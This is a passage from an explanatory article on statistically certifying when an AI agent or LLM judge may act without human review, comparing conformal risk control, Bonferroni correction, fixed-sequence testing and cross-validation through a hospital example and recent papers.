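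The weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. In its basic form, conformal risk control adds one imaginary failure to the sample. For a 95% target, 19 cases without a real failure are enough, since 1/20 is 5%, while a test of one preset threshold needs 59. An average guarantee may be enough for an organisation that runs many separate policies and cares about their combined error rate, but it should not satisfy a hospital that is about to rely on one policy.

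### What the search costs

The price of a correction is easiest to see when there are no failures among the accepted cases. A threshold passes at a 95% target with K candidates if 0.95^n ≤ 0.05/K, where n is the number of accepted cases:

| Design | Accepted cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| One threshold fixed in advance | 59 |
| Bonferroni, 5 thresholds | 90 |
| Bonferroni, 21 thresholds | 118 |
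| Bonferroni, 40 thresholds | 131 |
| Bonferroni, 375 thresholds | 174 |
| Even split | 59 + 59 = 118 |
| Fixed-sequence testing | 59 at every threshold tested |

The correction needs fewer cases than an even split for up to 20 candidate thresholds, the same number for 21, and more after that. The number it needs grows slowly, by about 45 cases for every tenfold increase in thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing needs no more cases than a single preset test, as long as each threshold in the order accepts at least 59 cases.

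The development and qualification sets don't have to be the same size. A hospital that could choose a threshold using 30 accepted cases would need only 89 in all, with the other 59 used for qualification. But a threshold chosen on so few cases may easily be a poor one.

Most audits have many failures, and there the comparison favours using all the cases both to choose and to certify a threshold. For 750 cases divided evenly, the earlier approximation gave a required margin of about 6.2 points for a 90% chance of qualifying. If all 750 cases are used for both, the adopted threshold needs an estimate only 3.9 points above the target with a Bonferroni correction for 40 thresholds, and 2.1 points with fixed-sequence testing. For Claude Sonnet 5, each extra point of reliability required about three more points of review. At that rate, the hospital would save about 7 points of review with the correction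 and 12 with the fixed sequence. If a threshold fails, the hospital can also fall back on the next more cautious one instead of searching for new cases.

With thousands of cases, the choice of method matters less. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 4,000 images to set a threshold for labelling objects in photographs, choosing from 1,001 candidates. With the error limit at 50%, the median image received five labels under Bonferroni and six under fixed-sequence testing. They also tried bounds that hold at every possible threshold, without a fixed list of candidates, but found them very conservative with fewer than about 100,000 cases.

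Splitting the cases has an advantage when nobody can count the candidates in the search. The hospital can't list in advance the prompts it will write after reading the agent's failures, so it has no K to divide by. A separate qualification set accounts for the search without a description of it.

### Judges that decide when to abstain

Researchers have applied these methods to language models that grade other models' answers, where the decision is much like the hospital's. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) gives a guarantee on how often a judge that compares chatbot answers agrees with people on the judgments the system accepts. It uses the standard certification method, which Gan and colleagues found too lenient on one collection of correlated runs, and accounting for the search doesn't correct for related cases.

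*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) certifies a policy with two thresholds. A judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, without seeing a reference answer. If its uncertainty is at or below the first threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise the judge receives three web search results and tries again, and the system accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is at or below the second threshold. The remaining cases would go to a person, but the researchers did not carry out that step.

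They tested four judges on two models' answers to 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, and repeated the experiment over 100 random splits into calibration and test halves. With a 20% limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts, the second attempt greatly increased the share of cases the system could accept. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, the share rose from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA.

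The proof behind these figures covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. The researchers chose the pair by searching every combination of uncertainty values in the calibration half, which can mean a million pairs, and used the ordinary 95% bound for each. They acknowledge this in an appendix and repeat the analysis with a Bonferroni correction for the whole grid. These are the shares of cases accepted by the same judge at the same 20% limit:

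| Dataset | Uncorrected search | Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 100% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 30% |

Only the right-hand column gives the promised guarantee for the chosen pair. Badshah and colleagues argue that the uncorrected search works well enough, but their evidence is that the average error rate on the test halves never exceeded the limit, which is the weaker kind of guarantee. On NQ-Open and HotpotQA this judge's average was 18%, and they report that results typically varied by one or two points between splits. If the variation was roughly normal, between one split in fifty and one in six went over 20%. They don't give that share, which is the figure needed to test their claim.

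The researchers are probably right that the correction is far too strict, since most of the million pairs accept nearly the same cases. For a single threshold, their formula follows the fixed-sequence idea by requiring the bound to hold at every stricter threshold too. Applied literally, the formula would certify no threshold, because a threshold that accepts only one verdict, even a correct one, has an upper bound of 95% on its error rate. Pairs of thresholds have no natural order, so the researchers would have had to find one.

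*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also selects two parameters together, but its guarantee accounts for the search. Its algorithm first finds the pairs for which it can certify both an error rate within the limit and a minimum share of accepted cases. It then picks the one with the highest lower bound on usefulness, or returns "infeasible" if there are none.

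### What other data must still settle

The guarantee covers only the candidates on the hospital's list, and it holds only if the outcomes of the certifying cases did not influence that list.

Some additions to the list require few extra cases. To compare two confidence signals at 40 thresholds each, the hospital has 80 candidates and needs 144 accepted cases without a failure instead of 131. With five prompts at 40 thresholds each, it needs 162, and it must write all five prompts beforehand and run the agent with each one. It can include several rule families in the same way if every version is on the list. A learned rule is harder to include because the hospital can't list the rules that an algorithm might fit to the certifying cases.

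The testing order matters even more, since the first threshold in a fixed sequence is tested at the full 5%. A hospital that looks at the outcomes and moves the threshold with the best result to the front of the order is again running an uncorrected search. Choosing the target, the confidence level or any division of the 5% among starting points after seeing the outcomes creates the same problem.

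When there is no obvious order in which to test the candidates, the hospital can learn one from part of the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this for a program that finds objects in images. It had three error rates to control and three thresholds, which could be combined in 6,250 ways. They used one part of the calibration images to find a path of combinations along which the three error rates were about equally easy to certify, and then tested along that path on the other part. Pareto Testing, a method that Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues published in 2023, splits the calibration cases for the same reason. So a method that was supposed to make a development set unnecessary still uses one, though only to put the candidates in order.

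The hospital can also combine the two approaches. It uses the development set to choose the signal, prompts and rule family, and to fix a sequence of thresholds instead of a single one. It then runs the fixed-sequence test on the qualification set. For example, GLM-5.2's frozen policy, with 10.9% review, failed at a target of 0.76, but a policy with 32.0% review would have passed on the same cases. A hospital that had specified the sequence beforehand would probably have lowered review to about 32% and obtained a valid certificate without needing new patients.

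### Cross-validation and the policy it describes

Cross-validation also uses every case for both jobs, by rotating which cases are held out. It is a good way to compare methods, but its score doesn't describe the one policy that the hospital will adopt:

| Method | What the hospital does | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | Scores each candidate setting on the held-out parts and keeps the best | The winning setting, with selection optimism |
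| Nested cross-validation | Repeats the whole selection in each round and scores the result on the held-out part | The average policy that the selection procedure produces |
| Cross-fitting | Scores each case with a model trained on the other parts | Several models' signals, pooled under one threshold |
| Separate qualification set | Tests one frozen policy | That policy |

Suppose a hospital uses nested cross-validation, with 750 cases split into five parts. In each round, the hospital selects a policy on 600 cases and scores it on the other 150. The five rounds choose thresholds of 75%, 85%, 85%, 85% and 90%, and the average score is 0.81. The hospital then repeats the selection on all 750 cases and adopts the resulting threshold, perhaps 80%, which none of the five rounds tested. The 0.81 estimates the average reliability of the policies this procedure selects from 600 cases.

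When a selection rule aims just above the target, the average performance of its chosen policies can hide how often it chooses one that fails. In the earlier example where confidence was pure noise, the chosen policies were close to the target on average, but the procedure chose a failing policy in about half of all samples. A hospital that adopts one policy needs to know whether that policy meets the target.

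The hospital can't calculate an ordinary binomial lower bound from the 0.81 either. Any two of the five selection sets share 450 of their 600 cases, so the five scores aren't independent. If all five rounds and the final run choose the same threshold, the 0.81 describes the adopted policy fairly well. That agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't certify the policy.

When a signal comes from a trained model, cross-fitting scores each case with a model that was not trained on it, as the ten-fold scoring in *LEASH* did. Badshah and colleagues trained two such signals on the judge's internal activations, dividing the calibration cases into five parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other four. At a 10% error limit, the better signal raised the share of accepted verdicts on HotpotQA from 4% to 44%. The threshold still comes from a search over the same cases, so the hospital also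 needs fixed-sequence testing, a correction or a separate set of cases.

As in *LEASH*, the hospital usually ends up using a new model trained on all the cases. If it keeps one of the five models instead, only the fifth of the cases held out from that model can serve as an independent test.
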